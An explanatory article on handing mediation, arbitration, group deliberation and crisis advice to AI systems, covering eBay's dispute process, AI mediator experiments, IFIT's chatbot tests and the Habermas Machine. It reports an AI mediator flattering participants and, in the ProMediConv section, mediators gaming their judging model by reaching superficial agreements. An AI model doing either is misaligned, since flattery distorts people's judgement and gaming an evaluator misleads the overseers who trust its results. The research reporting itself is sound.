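# Delegating conflict resolution and crisis management to AI

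## What can be handed to an AI system in a conflict or a crisis

Delegating conflict resolution or crisis management to AI means giving software some of the work that negotiators, mediators, arbitrators, meeting chairs and crisis staffs do. That work ranges from explaining a rule to one side of a dispute to issuing a decision that both sides must obey. Most of the systems now under discussion run on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but companies were automating parts of dispute resolution long before these existed. How much people give up by delegating depends mainly on who makes the decision and whom it binds.

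### Who decides, and whom the decision binds

In a negotiation, the parties decide for themselves, and a deal binds only those who agree to it. People often have someone else negotiate for them, such as a lawyer or an estate agent. An AI system in this role is called an AI delegate, and the person or organisation it acts for is its principal.

Mediation adds a neutral third person, but the parties still decide. UNCITRAL (2021), the United Nations commission on trade law, explains in its notes for practitioners that a mediator helps the parties communicate and "has no authority to impose a solution". The parties can usually leave at any time, and they are bound only if they sign a settlement. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 21 mediators, many of whom described their work as steering people without any power over them. One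 said, "The mediator's job is not to decide." An AI mediator is a system that helps parties reach their own agreement but cannot impose one.

In arbitration, the parties agree, usually in a contract, to let someone else decide their dispute. The arbitrator's decision, called the award, binds both parties. A court can annul the award ("set it aside"), but normally only on limited grounds. An AI arbitrator is a system that drafts or makes the award.

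Group deliberation involves more people, such as the members of a tenants' association or a citizens' assembly. They discuss a question and then vote or adopt a text, and the result may bind those who opposed it. Software can help by writing a group statement, a text meant to express what the members can jointly endorse. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) cites an earlier system of this kind, which collects individual opinions and revises its draft over several rounds.

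Crisis management differs from the other tasks because there may be no agreement to reach and no time to negotiate. In a flood, a bank run or a military standoff, an official or commander decides within hours or minutes, and the decision affects people whom nobody consulted. A crisis adviser is an AI system that assesses the danger and recommends actions to the person deciding. A crisis agent chooses and carries out the actions itself.

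Real processes mix these forms. Many contracts call for mediation first and arbitration if it fails. UNCITRAL notes that many jurisdictions bar a mediator from later arbitrating the same dispute unless the parties agree. This restriction makes sense because people tell a mediator things they would not tell a judge. A change of settings could switch a single AI system from mediator to arbitrator.

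### Five degrees of delegation

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and the well-known levels of driving automation descend from it. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable system has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

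Their scale describes one user and one agent. A dispute has at least two sides, so a scale for disputes has to track who settles the terms:

1. The system informs. A buyer whose parcel has not come after four days learns that parcels from that seller's area take seven days on average. Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, gives this example from eBay, where he built the complaint process. The buyer calmed down, the parcel arrived, and there was never a dispute.
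2. The system runs the conversation. Two flatmates have fallen out over cleaning, and a chatbot takes them through it one issue at a time, asking questions and cooling the language.
3. The system proposes terms. A separating couple each enter their priorities, and the software suggests a schedule for the children, which either of them can refuse. Rechtwijzer, a Dutch platform that Cho and colleagues describe, used people's stated priorities to find points of agreement and recommend solutions.
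4. The system decides, subject to human approval. A shop's software finds that a customer is owed a refund, and an employee must confirm it before any money moves. This check is human review, and it is worth about as much as the attention that the employee gives it.
5. The system decides alone. On eBay, a buyer who won an auction and failed to pay could receive a strike with no person involved, and too many strikes in too short a period cost the buyer the account.

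A system can be highly autonomous in Feng and colleagues' sense without having power over the outcome. A mediating chatbot, for example, may send every message without anyone's approval, which makes its users close to observers, and still decide nothing. The biggest step is from the third degree to the fourth. A party who dislikes the terms can reject them up to the third degree, but from the fourth on, the only person who can do so may be an employee with no stake in the dispute.

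Even at the fifth degree, people usually still review some cases. Rule reports that eBay automatically granted every buyer's first appeal against a strike, without telling buyers, and that staff read only second appeals. Because 98% of appeals concerned a first strike, millions of automated cases left staff only a few thousand a year to review.

### Reservation value and joint gains

Suppose an owner would pay up to $42,000 for an extension, and a builder would accept as little as $35,000 to build it. These figures are their reservation values, the worst deal each would accept rather than have no deal. Any price between them leaves both better off than no deal. At $38,000, for instance, the owner pays $4,000 less than their maximum and the builder receives $3,000 more than their minimum.

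Each side's limit depends on what it could do without a deal. Sebenius (2016) writes in *BATNAs in Negotiation* that a deal is acceptable only if both sides prefer it to their best alternative. If a rival firm has quoted the owner $42,000 for the same work, the owner has no reason to pay this builder more. If another rival then offers to do it for $34,000, the owner's limit drops below the lowest price the builder will accept, and no price will suit both. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, a teaching note from MIT, calls this a negative bargaining range, in which the two sides won't settle unless at least one changes its limit.

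Neither side knows the other's limit, and each has good reason to hide its own. A builder who learned of the $42,000 limit would ask for $41,900. So both sides bluff, and they miss some deals that would have helped them both. A third party whom both sides trusted with their figures could tell them at once whether a deal was possible, which is an old argument for using a mediator. The mediator's notes would also be worth stealing, because they would contain both limits.

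Price is rarely the only issue, and parties can create extra value, called joint gains, by trading issues that they weigh differently. Suppose the owner and the builder must also agree on a starting date. The owner divides 100 points of importance into 70 for price and 30 for the date. The builder, who has another job waiting, gives 30 to price and 70 to the date. If they split both issues evenly, the owner gets 35 + 15 = 50 points and the builder gets 15 + 35 = 50. If instead the owner gets the price it wants and the builder gets the date it wants, each has 70 points, 20 more than under the even split.

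Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, score experimental disputes this way. They multiply each issue's weight by how fully the outcome meets that party's wish, from zero to one, then add up the results across issues and across both parties. They also measure the room for trades as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights (a standard measure of how closely the proportions in two lists of numbers match). Identical priorities give zero, and those of the owner and the builder give about 0.28. If both had put 70 on price and 30 on date, their points would total 100 however they divided things, so neither could gain a point without the other losing one.

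Mediators use a story about an orange to teach that people in a dispute may want different things. Two people are fighting over the orange, one for the pulp and the other for the rind. Cutting it in half is fair, but each person gets only half of the part they want when they could have had all of it. To avoid that waste, somebody has to find out why each of them wants the orange, and angry people do not readily say. Hale and Gratch, among others, have begun to test whether an AI system can get them to explain.

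### Why people want to delegate

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) reports that demand for mediation far exceeds what human mediators can handle. It cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive talks with the parties before the session in civil cases, and 61% did so in family cases. Other disputes never reach a neutral person because of the money and time involved. Rule found it hard to persuade anyone to pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute, and *Digital Justice* (Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh, 2014) points out that even the cheaper alternatives to court require people to turn up and give their time. Software can answer at any hour and talk to every party at once, and in a crisis, where minutes may count, speed alone can justify using it. People also hope that software will be impartial, since it has no personal ties to the parties.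 However, they judge a system partly by who runs it. Rule had assumed that eBay could credibly act as a neutral because it was neither buyer nor seller, but users rarely saw it that way, since eBay set their fees and could suspend their accounts.

### Online dispute resolution before language models

Online dispute resolution began with human mediators. In 1999 the legal scholar Ethan Katsh ran a pilot for eBay in which mediators worked over the internet instead of in person. About 200 cases came in over two weeks, as Katsh recalls in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *The Evolution of ODR*, and they probably took more human effort than the 60 million disputes a year that eBay later handled. Mediators could not have handled that volume, since even a staff of 1,000 would have had 60,000 disputes each per year.

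After taking the work in-house in 2003, eBay instead built a process with several stages. Software first helped the complainant work out whether the item had never arrived or was not as described. The two sides then negotiated through structured messages. If that failed, eBay and its payment company PayPal decided the case, and either side could move the dispute to the next stage without the other's consent. Rule's team thought a final decision was necessary because some users, such as a seller who already had the money, gained by stalling. ABA Journal's *Tax boards use an online system to resolve disputes* reports that software alone resolved 90% of the disputes, and describes how the approach spread to property tax appeals. UNCITRAL's *Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* (2016), non-binding guidance for low-value cross-border sales, describes a similar process in which the parties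 negotiate on a platform, then get help from a neutral, then move to a final stage if they still have not settled.

Blind bidding, the other main invention, dealt with disputes over a sum of money. Insurers were its biggest users. Each side types in a secret figure, and the software reveals neither unless they are close enough to settle. By 2007 the best-known provider, Cybersettle, had handled over 160,000 transactions and more than $1 billion in settlements (PropertyCasualty360, *Cybersettle launches new settlement system*, 2007). General Electric's oil and gas division tried a version in Italy for supplier disputes under $65,000. Each side entered three hidden figures (Sanchez, *Computers step in for lawyers at GE*, 2011).

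Gabuthy and Marchand (2004) set out the usual rule in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?* If the defendant's offer meets or exceeds the claimant's demand, the case settles at the demand, though Cybersettle used the midpoint. If the offer is lower than the demand, the case settles halfway between the two as long as the demand is no more than about 30% above the offer. For example, an offer of $10,000 against a demand of $12,500 produces a settlement of $11,250, while the same offer against a demand of $14,000 produces no settlement.

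Gabuthy and Marchand show why the 30% margin may not turn many near misses into settlements. With a margin of δ, their model gives the defendant's best offer as the defendant's true maximum multiplied by 2(1 + δ)/(δ² + 4δ + 2). With no margin that factor is 1, and the defendant offers the full maximum. With a margin of 30% it is 0.79. An insurer willing to pay $10,000 therefore offers $7,900, and the margin extends that to $10,270, close to the $10,000 the insurer would have offered without it. In their laboratory test, over 40 rounds of bargaining, the margin made people bid more aggressively, though less so where a breakdown was a more credible threat, and agreements did not become more common. People would probably adjust their behaviour to the rules of cleverer systems too.

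These older tools worked with menus, forms and numbers. They suited a missing parcel or an insurance claim, but the law firm Pinsent Masons warned that complex claims would not fit a simple blind auction. A language model can respond to a grievance stated in the complainant's own words, so it could also be used in divorces, workplace feuds and border disputes, where the stakes are higher and the right answer is much less clear.

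eBay's automatic strikes for unpaid items already raise the four questions on which the case for any such delegation depends. Does it work? Clearing millions of cases is one measure, and whether the strikes went to the right people is another. Is it legitimate, meaning do those who lose have reason to accept the result? That differs from perceived legitimacy, which is whether they do accept it, and a buyer may put up with a strike simply because there is nowhere else to shop. Who is accountable, in the sense of having a duty to explain a wrong decision, correct it and bear its consequences? And who can tilt the outcome? eBay wrote the rules, held the data and collected fees from sellers. With a language model in the middle, the parties can try as well, through what they type.

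## AI mediators between disputing parties, from roommates to armed groups

An AI mediator first interviews each side privately to infer what they want and how they feel. It then follows their joint conversation, decides when to step in, and writes a message or proposes a trade. The parties can accept, argue or leave. In separate 2026 studies, Bergen and Kraus built the private interview, and Hale and Gratch put a mediator into a live dispute.

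### The private interview

Bergen and Kraus's system prepares one person for a later mediation run by a human. Each participant played one of three roommates who disagree about chores, quiet hours and guests. The other two roommates were fictional, and the researchers chose their preferences so that good trades existed. For example, one needed strict quiet, while the other was relaxed about noise except during exams. The system was not given this information, which a human mediator meeting one party alone would also lack. It therefore cannot identify trades between the parties by itself, but it can interview all of them at the same time.

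Four modules, each running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, pass their work along in a fixed order:

- A prediction module estimates eleven things about the participant, such as which issue matters most to them, their mood, and whether they lean towards cooperating or competing.
- A dialogue module uses those estimates to write the next message. It works through eight phases, including priorities, possible trade-offs and how the roommates might see things. Its instructions limit it to three short sentences, generally with one question, and tell it not to offer solutions.
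- A critic module checks each draft before the participant sees it and can send it back, for instance because it contains two questions.
- A summary module writes a report for the human mediator on the person's interests, emotional themes and the topics to concentrate on.

In a typical exchange, a user says they don't want to dust or vacuum. The system replies that this is reasonable, and that the key is to pair it with something they are willing to do. It also has instructions to introduce itself as the mediator without mentioning AI, but to answer honestly if someone asks.

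In the first study, 38 students talked for eight to ten minutes, 20 with the software and 18 with a human mediator. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the software and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the humans. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by about the same amount in both groups. Only the human mediators significantly raised students' confidence in their own negotiating, and only the software left them feeling significantly better prepared to handle frustration. Neither made students feel better prepared to understand the other roommates, a major purpose of such preparation. The software estimated participants' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

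The AI mediator also flattered people, with affirming remarks in 36.6% of its messages, against 18.9% of the human mediators'. Participants rated the three issues as slightly more important after talking to the software (up 0.20 on average), while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important (down 0.36). That is a bad sign, because someone who cares more about every issue has less to trade. The critic module had rejected only 2.6% of the messages. It judged each one separately, so it could miss the combined effect of kind remarks that are harmless individually.

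Bergen and Kraus then told the system to validate less, challenge vague answers and ask how likely the person's plan was to work. They also made the critic stricter. In a test with 22 students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Confidence in negotiating still rose, from 3.68 to 4.41, but the rise in trust was no longer significant. That may be chance in such a small group, or people may gain less trust in a mediator that pushes back. Bergen and Kraus do not report whether the students still held rigidly to their positions, which was the problem the changes were meant to fix. Nobody in either study went on to negotiate, so the results show how prepared people felt, but not whether they would have reached better deals.

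### Stepping into the conversation

Hale and Gratch use a dispute between a buyer and a seller over a basketball jersey. The buyer ordered it for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies. After eight messages, either side can propose a final deal or walk away.

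The sellers were 164 people recruited online, of whom 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had a human one and 59 had none. GPT-4o always played the buyer. In an earlier collection of such disputes, talks had usually broken down when an angry seller answered an angry buyer, but many human buyers never showed anger, so the researchers used a model as the buyer to ensure there was a conflict to mediate. The human mediators were also recruited online and had one page of instructions and no professional training.

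In the AI condition, a small, fast model, GPT-5 mini, read the conversation after every message and rated the need for the mediator to step in from one to ten. Its instructions listed reasons to intervene, such as personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstanding, an impossible demand or a request for help. If the score was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. The human mediators worked from the same list. Both kinds of mediator could also see how many points each side had assigned to each issue. Outside the experiment, a mediator has to get that information through private interviews, in which people may not be fully truthful.

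The AI intervened 7.1 times per dispute and the human mediators 6.2 times, but the AI suggested trades much more often, at 38% of its opportunities to speak compared with 7% for the humans. One human mediator told the parties that both would have to make some compromises. In one deadlock, the AI proposed two packages. In the first, the buyer would post a brief apology, and the seller would remove or update the review the same day and give 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey at their own expense for a full refund, and both would post neutral updates.

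Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotion in the sellers' messages from zero to one. The combined score for anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 just before an AI intervention to 0.18 just after it, but did not fall significantly around the human mediators' messages. People who have just vented may calm down anyway, so Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. The score did not fall significantly there either. Compassion and joy rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with the AI, but the three groups did not differ significantly on this measure.

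However, the emotion scores are not very reliable. When human readers rated 50 of the sellers' messages, they agreed moderately with the model about anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all about sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). Part of the drop in "negative emotion" therefore reflects sadness and fear scores that barely matched the readers' ratings.

The evidence on joint gains is weaker. If the AI was finding good trades, its advantage over the human mediators should grow as the two sides' priorities diverge, because there is more to trade. The results suggest this, but only weakly. For the two sides' combined points, the p-value was 0.056, meaning that a pattern at least this strong would turn up by chance about one time in eighteen if there were no real effect. Hale and Gratch call this marginally significant, since the usual threshold is 0.05. The p-value was 0.04 for the seller's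 points alone and 0.16 for the buyer's. The analysis also leaves out the disputes without a mediator, so it can't show whether the AI improved outcomes or the novice mediators made them worse.

The AI mediator also did not clearly reduce how often parties walked away. They did so in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. In the earlier collection, which had people on both sides, parties walked away from only about one dispute in five. GPT-4o may have been a harder buyer to settle with than most people are.

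Hale and Gratch cite earlier work that also favours AI, including a finding that outside readers preferred a model's mediating messages to those of novices. A comparison with trained mediators in a live dispute between two people would be more informative than any of these results, and Hale and Gratch say that high-stakes professional use would need a test against trained mediators.

### When a settlement hides a failure

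Counting settlements can reward the wrong behaviour. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on 972 real mediation cases from Chinese casebooks, mostly disputes among neighbours, among relatives, between employers and workers, and between people claiming the same land. A language model turned each case into a dialogue that kept to the recorded facts. In the resulting benchmark, an AI mediator has up to 20 turns to resolve a dispute between parties simulated by language models, and another model judges whether it has succeeded.

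Besides the success rate, Wei and colleagues measure how much the mediator changes the parties. They place each party in one of four ordered states, borrowed from a psychological theory in which people change their behaviour in stages. They subtract each party's starting state from its final state, average the differences within each case, then average across all cases. A case scores 1 if three neighbours move up by two states, one state and none, and 0 if all three agree to a settlement but none has changed state.

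The two measures can rank systems differently. A mediator that Wei and colleagues trained on their own data settled 91% of cases and moved the parties by 0.99 of a state on average. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model run with a method that uses feedback from another model, settled only 77% but moved the parties by 1.09, more than any other system. Wei and colleagues also describe "short-cut resolution", in which a mediator exploits the judging model by reaching a superficial agreement before addressing everyone's claims. When eight experienced human mediators judged a sample of the dialogues, the cases they considered resolved tended to have larger shifts (a correlation of 0.74).

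Two models specialised in law settled fewer cases than any of the general ones, so the general models' failures were evidently not due to a lack of legal knowledge. The success rates are weak evidence about current systems, since the general models included GPT-3.5 and others released around the same time or slightly later. Short-cut resolution is more likely to persist in newer systems, because training a mediator to get agreements encourages it to take short cuts.

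The benchmark also reflects a particular idea of mediation. Its eleven strategies come mainly from Chinese practitioners' manuals and include enlisting a party's friend and telling a quarrelling couple not to dwell on who is right. Many Western mediators would find that too directive.

### What professional mediators would hand over

Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The mediators were mostly keen to hand over paperwork. Eight wanted help drafting agreements, which one said could take seven hours, and ten wanted live notes or suggested questions during a session. Sixteen were interested in an AI co-mediator that would support a session without taking it over.

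One divorce mediator would go further. She said that people sometimes overestimate their position and think they would do better in another process. She cannot tell them otherwise, but she said an AI system could give them the odds. She also imagined a future in which AI ran the sessions while she read transcripts and stepped in only when something went wrong. Another mediator thought that AI could replace judges but not mediators, because a judge weighs evidence while a mediator has to build trust.

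The same mediator had seen an AI system suggest a settlement figure, which then anchored the negotiation and stalled it. Concrete proposals seem to be the AI's main strength in the jersey experiment, but they may help less when a party can insist on a figure and claim that it came from a neutral machine.

Mediators can miss abuse that doesn't come up in the session. One mediator thought a half-hour meeting with a couple had gone quite well until the husband wrote to her that his wife was verbally abusive and that they could not do this together. She said she would not have noticed otherwise. Garcia Ayala and colleagues sketched, but did not build, a screening agent that would interview the parties beforehand and stop a mediation when it detected signs of violence. They also argued against this design, because a practised abuser may seem calm and cooperative while a frightened victim seems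 incoherent, so the software could favour the wrong person. Stopping the mediation could also keep a victim in a violent marriage for longer. One divorce mediator described clients who knowingly give up some of their legal rights because a quick settlement gets them out of such a marriage sooner than a court would.

### A priest, a teacher and a community leader

In a war or a criminal conflict, danger of this kind is normal, and the person asking for help may have no mediator to turn to. In *AI on the Frontline*, Bussemaker and Freeman (2025) tested what happens when such a person asks a chatbot for help. They work with the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a non-governmental organisation that advises on peace negotiations. They gave a chatbot one person's account of a conflict and asked it for advice, but did not have it mediate between armed groups.

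IFIT wrote three prompts with colleagues who knew the countries. In the first, a Jesuit priest in Michoacán, Mexico, has his church's consent to open a quiet dialogue with a local cartel and asks how to make contact. In the second, a schoolteacher in Darfur, Sudan, who belongs to a pro-democracy Resistance Committee, asks how to persuade both warring forces to give up power without endangering civilians. In the third, the leader of a Kurdish women's organisation in Aleppo, Syria, wants talks between communities after the fall of the Assad government. On 26 June 2025 the team gave each prompt to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, and kept only the first reply.

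Five IFIT staff members scored the replies without knowing which model had written them, and five others reviewed the mixed or borderline scores. On each of ten dimensions, a reply got 10 points for a "strong yes", 5 for a "yes", 0 for a "no" and minus 5 for a "strong no". The models averaged 26.7 out of 100, below the pass mark of 50, which is equivalent to an average of "yes" across the ten dimensions.

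| What the reviewers looked for | Average score in 2025, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Checks the facts of the conflict before advising | 0.2 |
| Checks who the user is and what they want | 0.1 |
| Puts achievable results ahead of ideology | 3.3 |
| Considers that negotiation may not be the best path | 2.7 |
| Acknowledges trade-offs | 1.3 |
| Discloses the risks of its suggestions | 2.2 |
| Recommends seeing the other side's perspective | 4.3 |
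| Puts local leadership and knowledge first | 5.7 |
| Suggests supporting measures, such as legal incentives | 5.2 |
| Deals with phases and sequence | 1.9 |

The replies to the priest illustrate the low scores. Much of the advice was sensible, such as approaching the cartel through trusted intermediaries and starting with small, time-limited agreements. But Claude also suggested proposing arrangements that "reduce heat from authorities", and DeepSeek suggested offering the cartel something it values, such as having the Church speak out against militarisation. Either suggestion could put the priest in legal trouble or make him look like the cartel's ally. Neither Claude nor DeepSeek asked which cartel was involved or whether anyone had already threatened him.

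IFIT reran the same three scenarios a year later, and the average score rose to 37.1, according to *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026). ChatGPT scored highest at 47.0, followed by Claude at 42.0 and Grok at 41.5, and none of the six reached 50. Only Gemini's score fell, from 37.8, the highest in 2025, to 30.6.

Better instructions had already made a bigger difference. In an August 2025 follow-up, IFIT added a paragraph before the user's question that told the model, among other things, to ask clarifying questions, disclose risks and acknowledge trade-offs. IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports an average gain of 17.3 points. ChatGPT rose from 24.8 to 59.7 and DeepSeek from 20.7 to 50.3, so both passed. With the added paragraph, the 2025 version of ChatGPT scored higher than its 2026 successor did without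 it.

Two things make that gain look larger than it should. First, IFIT took the instructions from its own scoring dimensions, so they told the models what they would be scored on. Second, IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025) shows that the retest used only the Syrian and Mexican cases, with twelve replies in all, while the original scores also included Sudan. On the two shared cases, the original average was 28.4 instead of 26.7, which cuts the gain to a little under 16 points, though that is still large. Even with explicit instructions to check the user's goals, the models averaged only 2.8 out of 10 for doing so.

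### Is IFIT's test fair?

This is a rough measure of how good the models are. Each model answered each prompt only once, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Claude scored 29.1 on Mexico and 13.8 on Sudan, so a change of a few points in an average over three replies may mean little.

The scoring may also have penalised models for being concise, which all three prompts asked them to be. Gemini and Grok, which always wrote the most, came first and second in 2025, while Claude and DeepSeek, which always wrote the least, came last. A longer reply has more chances to meet one of the ten criteria.

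The institute also wrote the prompts, chose the criteria and supplied the scorers. Hiding the models' names prevents favouritism between models, but it wouldn't correct a scale that was too harsh overall or reflected one school of peacemaking. Bussemaker and Freeman tried language models as scorers and found them too generous. A human benchmark would help most. IFIT did not score experienced mediators' written replies to the same paragraphs, so nobody knows whether 50 is a low or a high standard.

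Judging only first replies seems the least fair of the test's design choices, since a real user would write back. Bussemaker and Freeman answer that it treats all models alike, and that the first replies averaged 638 words, which is enough to judge. Their answer is strongest on the two items with the worst scores. A mediator meeting the priest for the first time would ask questions before saying much, but the models gave him pages of advice on how to contact a cartel, which he could have acted on without writing back. The test is therefore good evidence that 2025's free chatbots had a bad habit of giving advice before asking questions, and weaker evidence about how much they could help someone who knows how to use them.

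### Why the two sets of results differ

Some of the difference comes from the standards used. Hale and Gratch compared their AI mediator with novices who had read one page of instructions, while IFIT judged chatbots against a list of professional good practices, a test the novices might well have failed too.

Design accounts for more of the gap. Bergen and Kraus's software asks questions instead of handing out solutions because it is instructed to, whereas a general chatbot given a list of questions answers them. IFIT's follow-up suggests that developers could close part of the gap with little effort.

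Missing context is harder to fix. The jersey dispute can be described on a page, and the mediator has numbers showing what each side cares about. The priest could not describe his situation that completely, however many questions a chatbot asked him. He may not know whether the local commander can control his own men, or which police officers would pass on what he tells them. On such points he can only give a model his best guess, and its advice will be no better than that guess.

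Some disputes also affect people who aren't in the conversation. Both parties to the jersey dispute are typing, and hardly anyone else has a stake in it. In Michoacán only the priest is using the chatbot, but the cartel, its rivals, the state and the families of the missing can all wreck a deal or suffer from one. If the cartel agreed to leave the priest's village alone and moved its extortion to the next valley, the deal would score very well on joint gains, because that measure counts only the parties to the negotiation.

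Good average performance is a weaker reason to use an AI mediator when the stakes are higher. In Hale and Gratch's study, a seller who walked away lost a bonus of at most $3. Doing slightly better than the alternative across thousands of refund disputes is a good reason to use an AI mediator for them, since each failure does little harm and the parties can still complain elsewhere, but it is a poor reason to trust the mediator with a single message to a cartel.

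The studies also disagree on what success is. The laboratory studies measure feelings, points and deals within a single session, and IFIT counts signs of good practice in a text. Some of the professional mediators would call it a success if two colleagues could work together again, even without a signed agreement. In a war, a truce that lasts a month may be the start of peace or a chance to rearm, and it can take years to find out which. To test whether AI mediators help bring lasting peace, researchers would have to follow real talks for years, and they could hardly choose at random which villages get an AI mediator.

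## How an AI system writes a statement a divided group will accept

A mediator can help two roommates or a buyer and a seller because each side can accept or reject a deal. A town divided over closing a school often has no deal to sign, and no mediator could meet every resident, but the residents can still look for a group statement that most of them would endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known system for writing such a statement. The team built it at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how citizens should argue in public.

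### From five opinions to one text

The experiments put people in groups of about five and gave them a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write a private paragraph with an opinion and the reasons for it. Nobody in the group spoke to anyone else. From there the process ran as follows:

1. A language model reads all the opinions and writes a batch of candidate statements, 32 for example.
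2. A second model predicts, from each member's paragraph, how that member would rank the candidates.
3. A voting formula combines the predicted rankings to choose which candidates to show the group.
4. The members rank those candidates themselves, and the same formula picks a winner.
5. Each member privately criticises the winner. The first model writes new candidates in the light of the criticisms, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

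Finally, the members choose between the first winner and the revised one. A question takes about 15 minutes.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to a simulated election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), an essay by several of the designers, reports that this election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The team trained the first on statements that participants had rated highly, and the second on participants' own rankings. With this training, the small Chinchilla model predicted people's preferences better than a larger, newer model that was given only instructions. Both are now out of date, and a current model may not need the special training.

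### The Schulze method

Steps 3 and 4 need a rule that turns several rankings into one winner. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose seven neighbours rank three statements about how to spend a small grant:

| Number of neighbours | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Playground | Trees | Bike racks |
| 2 | Trees | Bike racks | Playground |
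| 2 | Bike racks | Playground | Trees |

Five of the seven prefer the playground to trees, five prefer trees to bike racks, and four prefer bike racks to the playground. Whichever statement wins, a majority would have preferred one of the others.

The Schulze method breaks the circle by comparing chains of victories, where a chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. The playground beats trees and trees beat bike racks, with five votes each time, so the chain from the playground to bike racks has a strength of five. Bike racks beat the playground directly, but with a strength of only four, so the playground ranks above bike racks. The playground also ranks above trees, and therefore wins, because its direct victory over trees has a strength of five, while the chain back from trees through bike racks has a strength of four.

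This rule also works well with near copies, which a language model is likely to produce when it writes 32 versions of one text. Suppose the list included a second playground statement in slightly different words. If the neighbours voted only for their favourite, the playground's three supporters might split two to one, and the playground would lose its lead. Under the Schulze method, the copy doesn't change any of the contests among the original three statements. One of the two playground statements still wins, as long as everyone ranks them next to each other.

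### Why the counting rule is a political choice

The formula that turns individual preferences into one collective choice is called an aggregation rule, and reasonable rules can disagree. Suppose five people score two statements out of 100:

| Statement | Four of the members | Fifth member | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 each | 10 | 74 | 10 |
| Y | 65 each | 60 | 64 | 60 |

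Someone who cares about the average will choose X, while someone who cares most about the worst-off member will choose Y, which nobody loves but everybody can accept. More data about the five people would not settle the choice, because it depends on how much four people's enthusiasm should count against one person's strong objection.

A 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine used scores like these, and its designers tried different rules for combining them, from taking the average to using only the worst-off member's score. The 2024 system uses rankings, which show that four people prefer X and one prefers Y, but not by how much, so X wins four to one. X would still win if the four scored it 66 instead of 90, even though its average would fall to 54.8.

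Tessler, Evans and colleagues object to scores because comparing the strength of different people's feelings is questionable, and because people may gain by exaggerating. For example, if the fifth member claimed 0 for X and 100 for Y, both averages would be 72 and X would lose its ten-point lead.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández accuses the designers of being utilitarian, which means believing that the best outcome is the one with the most satisfaction overall. The charge rests mainly on the 2022 system, which chose the statement with the highest average score. It fits the later system less well, because that system used rankings, which don't give amounts of satisfaction to add up. But in both versions the designers, rather than the people who had to live with the statement, picked the rule for choosing it.

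In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) point out that a vote can only choose among texts the model has already written, which leaves the model with much of the power over the agenda. Their method instead takes account of the members at every word. For each member, a language model with that member's opinion in its instructions gives every possible next word a probability. The member's score for a text is the sum of the logarithms of its words' probabilities. A search program then looks for the text whose lowest score from any member is as high as possible.

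In Blair and Larson's tests, this method served the least satisfied group member better than the Habermas Machine did, but the members were language models. The score also measures how likely the stand-in is to write the text, which is not quite the same as how likely the real person is to sign it.

Blair and Larson also consider groups that would accept a lottery among several statements. The program chooses the odds that maximize the product of the members' expected satisfaction. Suppose three of five members want only statement P and two want only statement Q. If P has probability p, the product is p³(1 − p)², which is largest when p is 0.6, so the three get their statement 60% of the time and the two get theirs 40%. No subgroup could do better by taking a share of the probability proportional to its size and deciding by itself how to use it. This is fair to the minority, but a council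 would struggle to explain to residents that it had chosen their common position by lottery.

An AI system can also use several statements instead of one to represent a divided group. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes AI delegates that deliberate on people's behalf, mentions a method by Fish and colleagues for selecting a set of statements that represents a group's opinions proportionally. It also mentions Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements and software maps the clusters of opinion. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) explains that each tool has a built-in definition of "representative". Polls treat a small random sample as representative of everyone, while Pol.is looks for statements that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common.

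### What the experiments found

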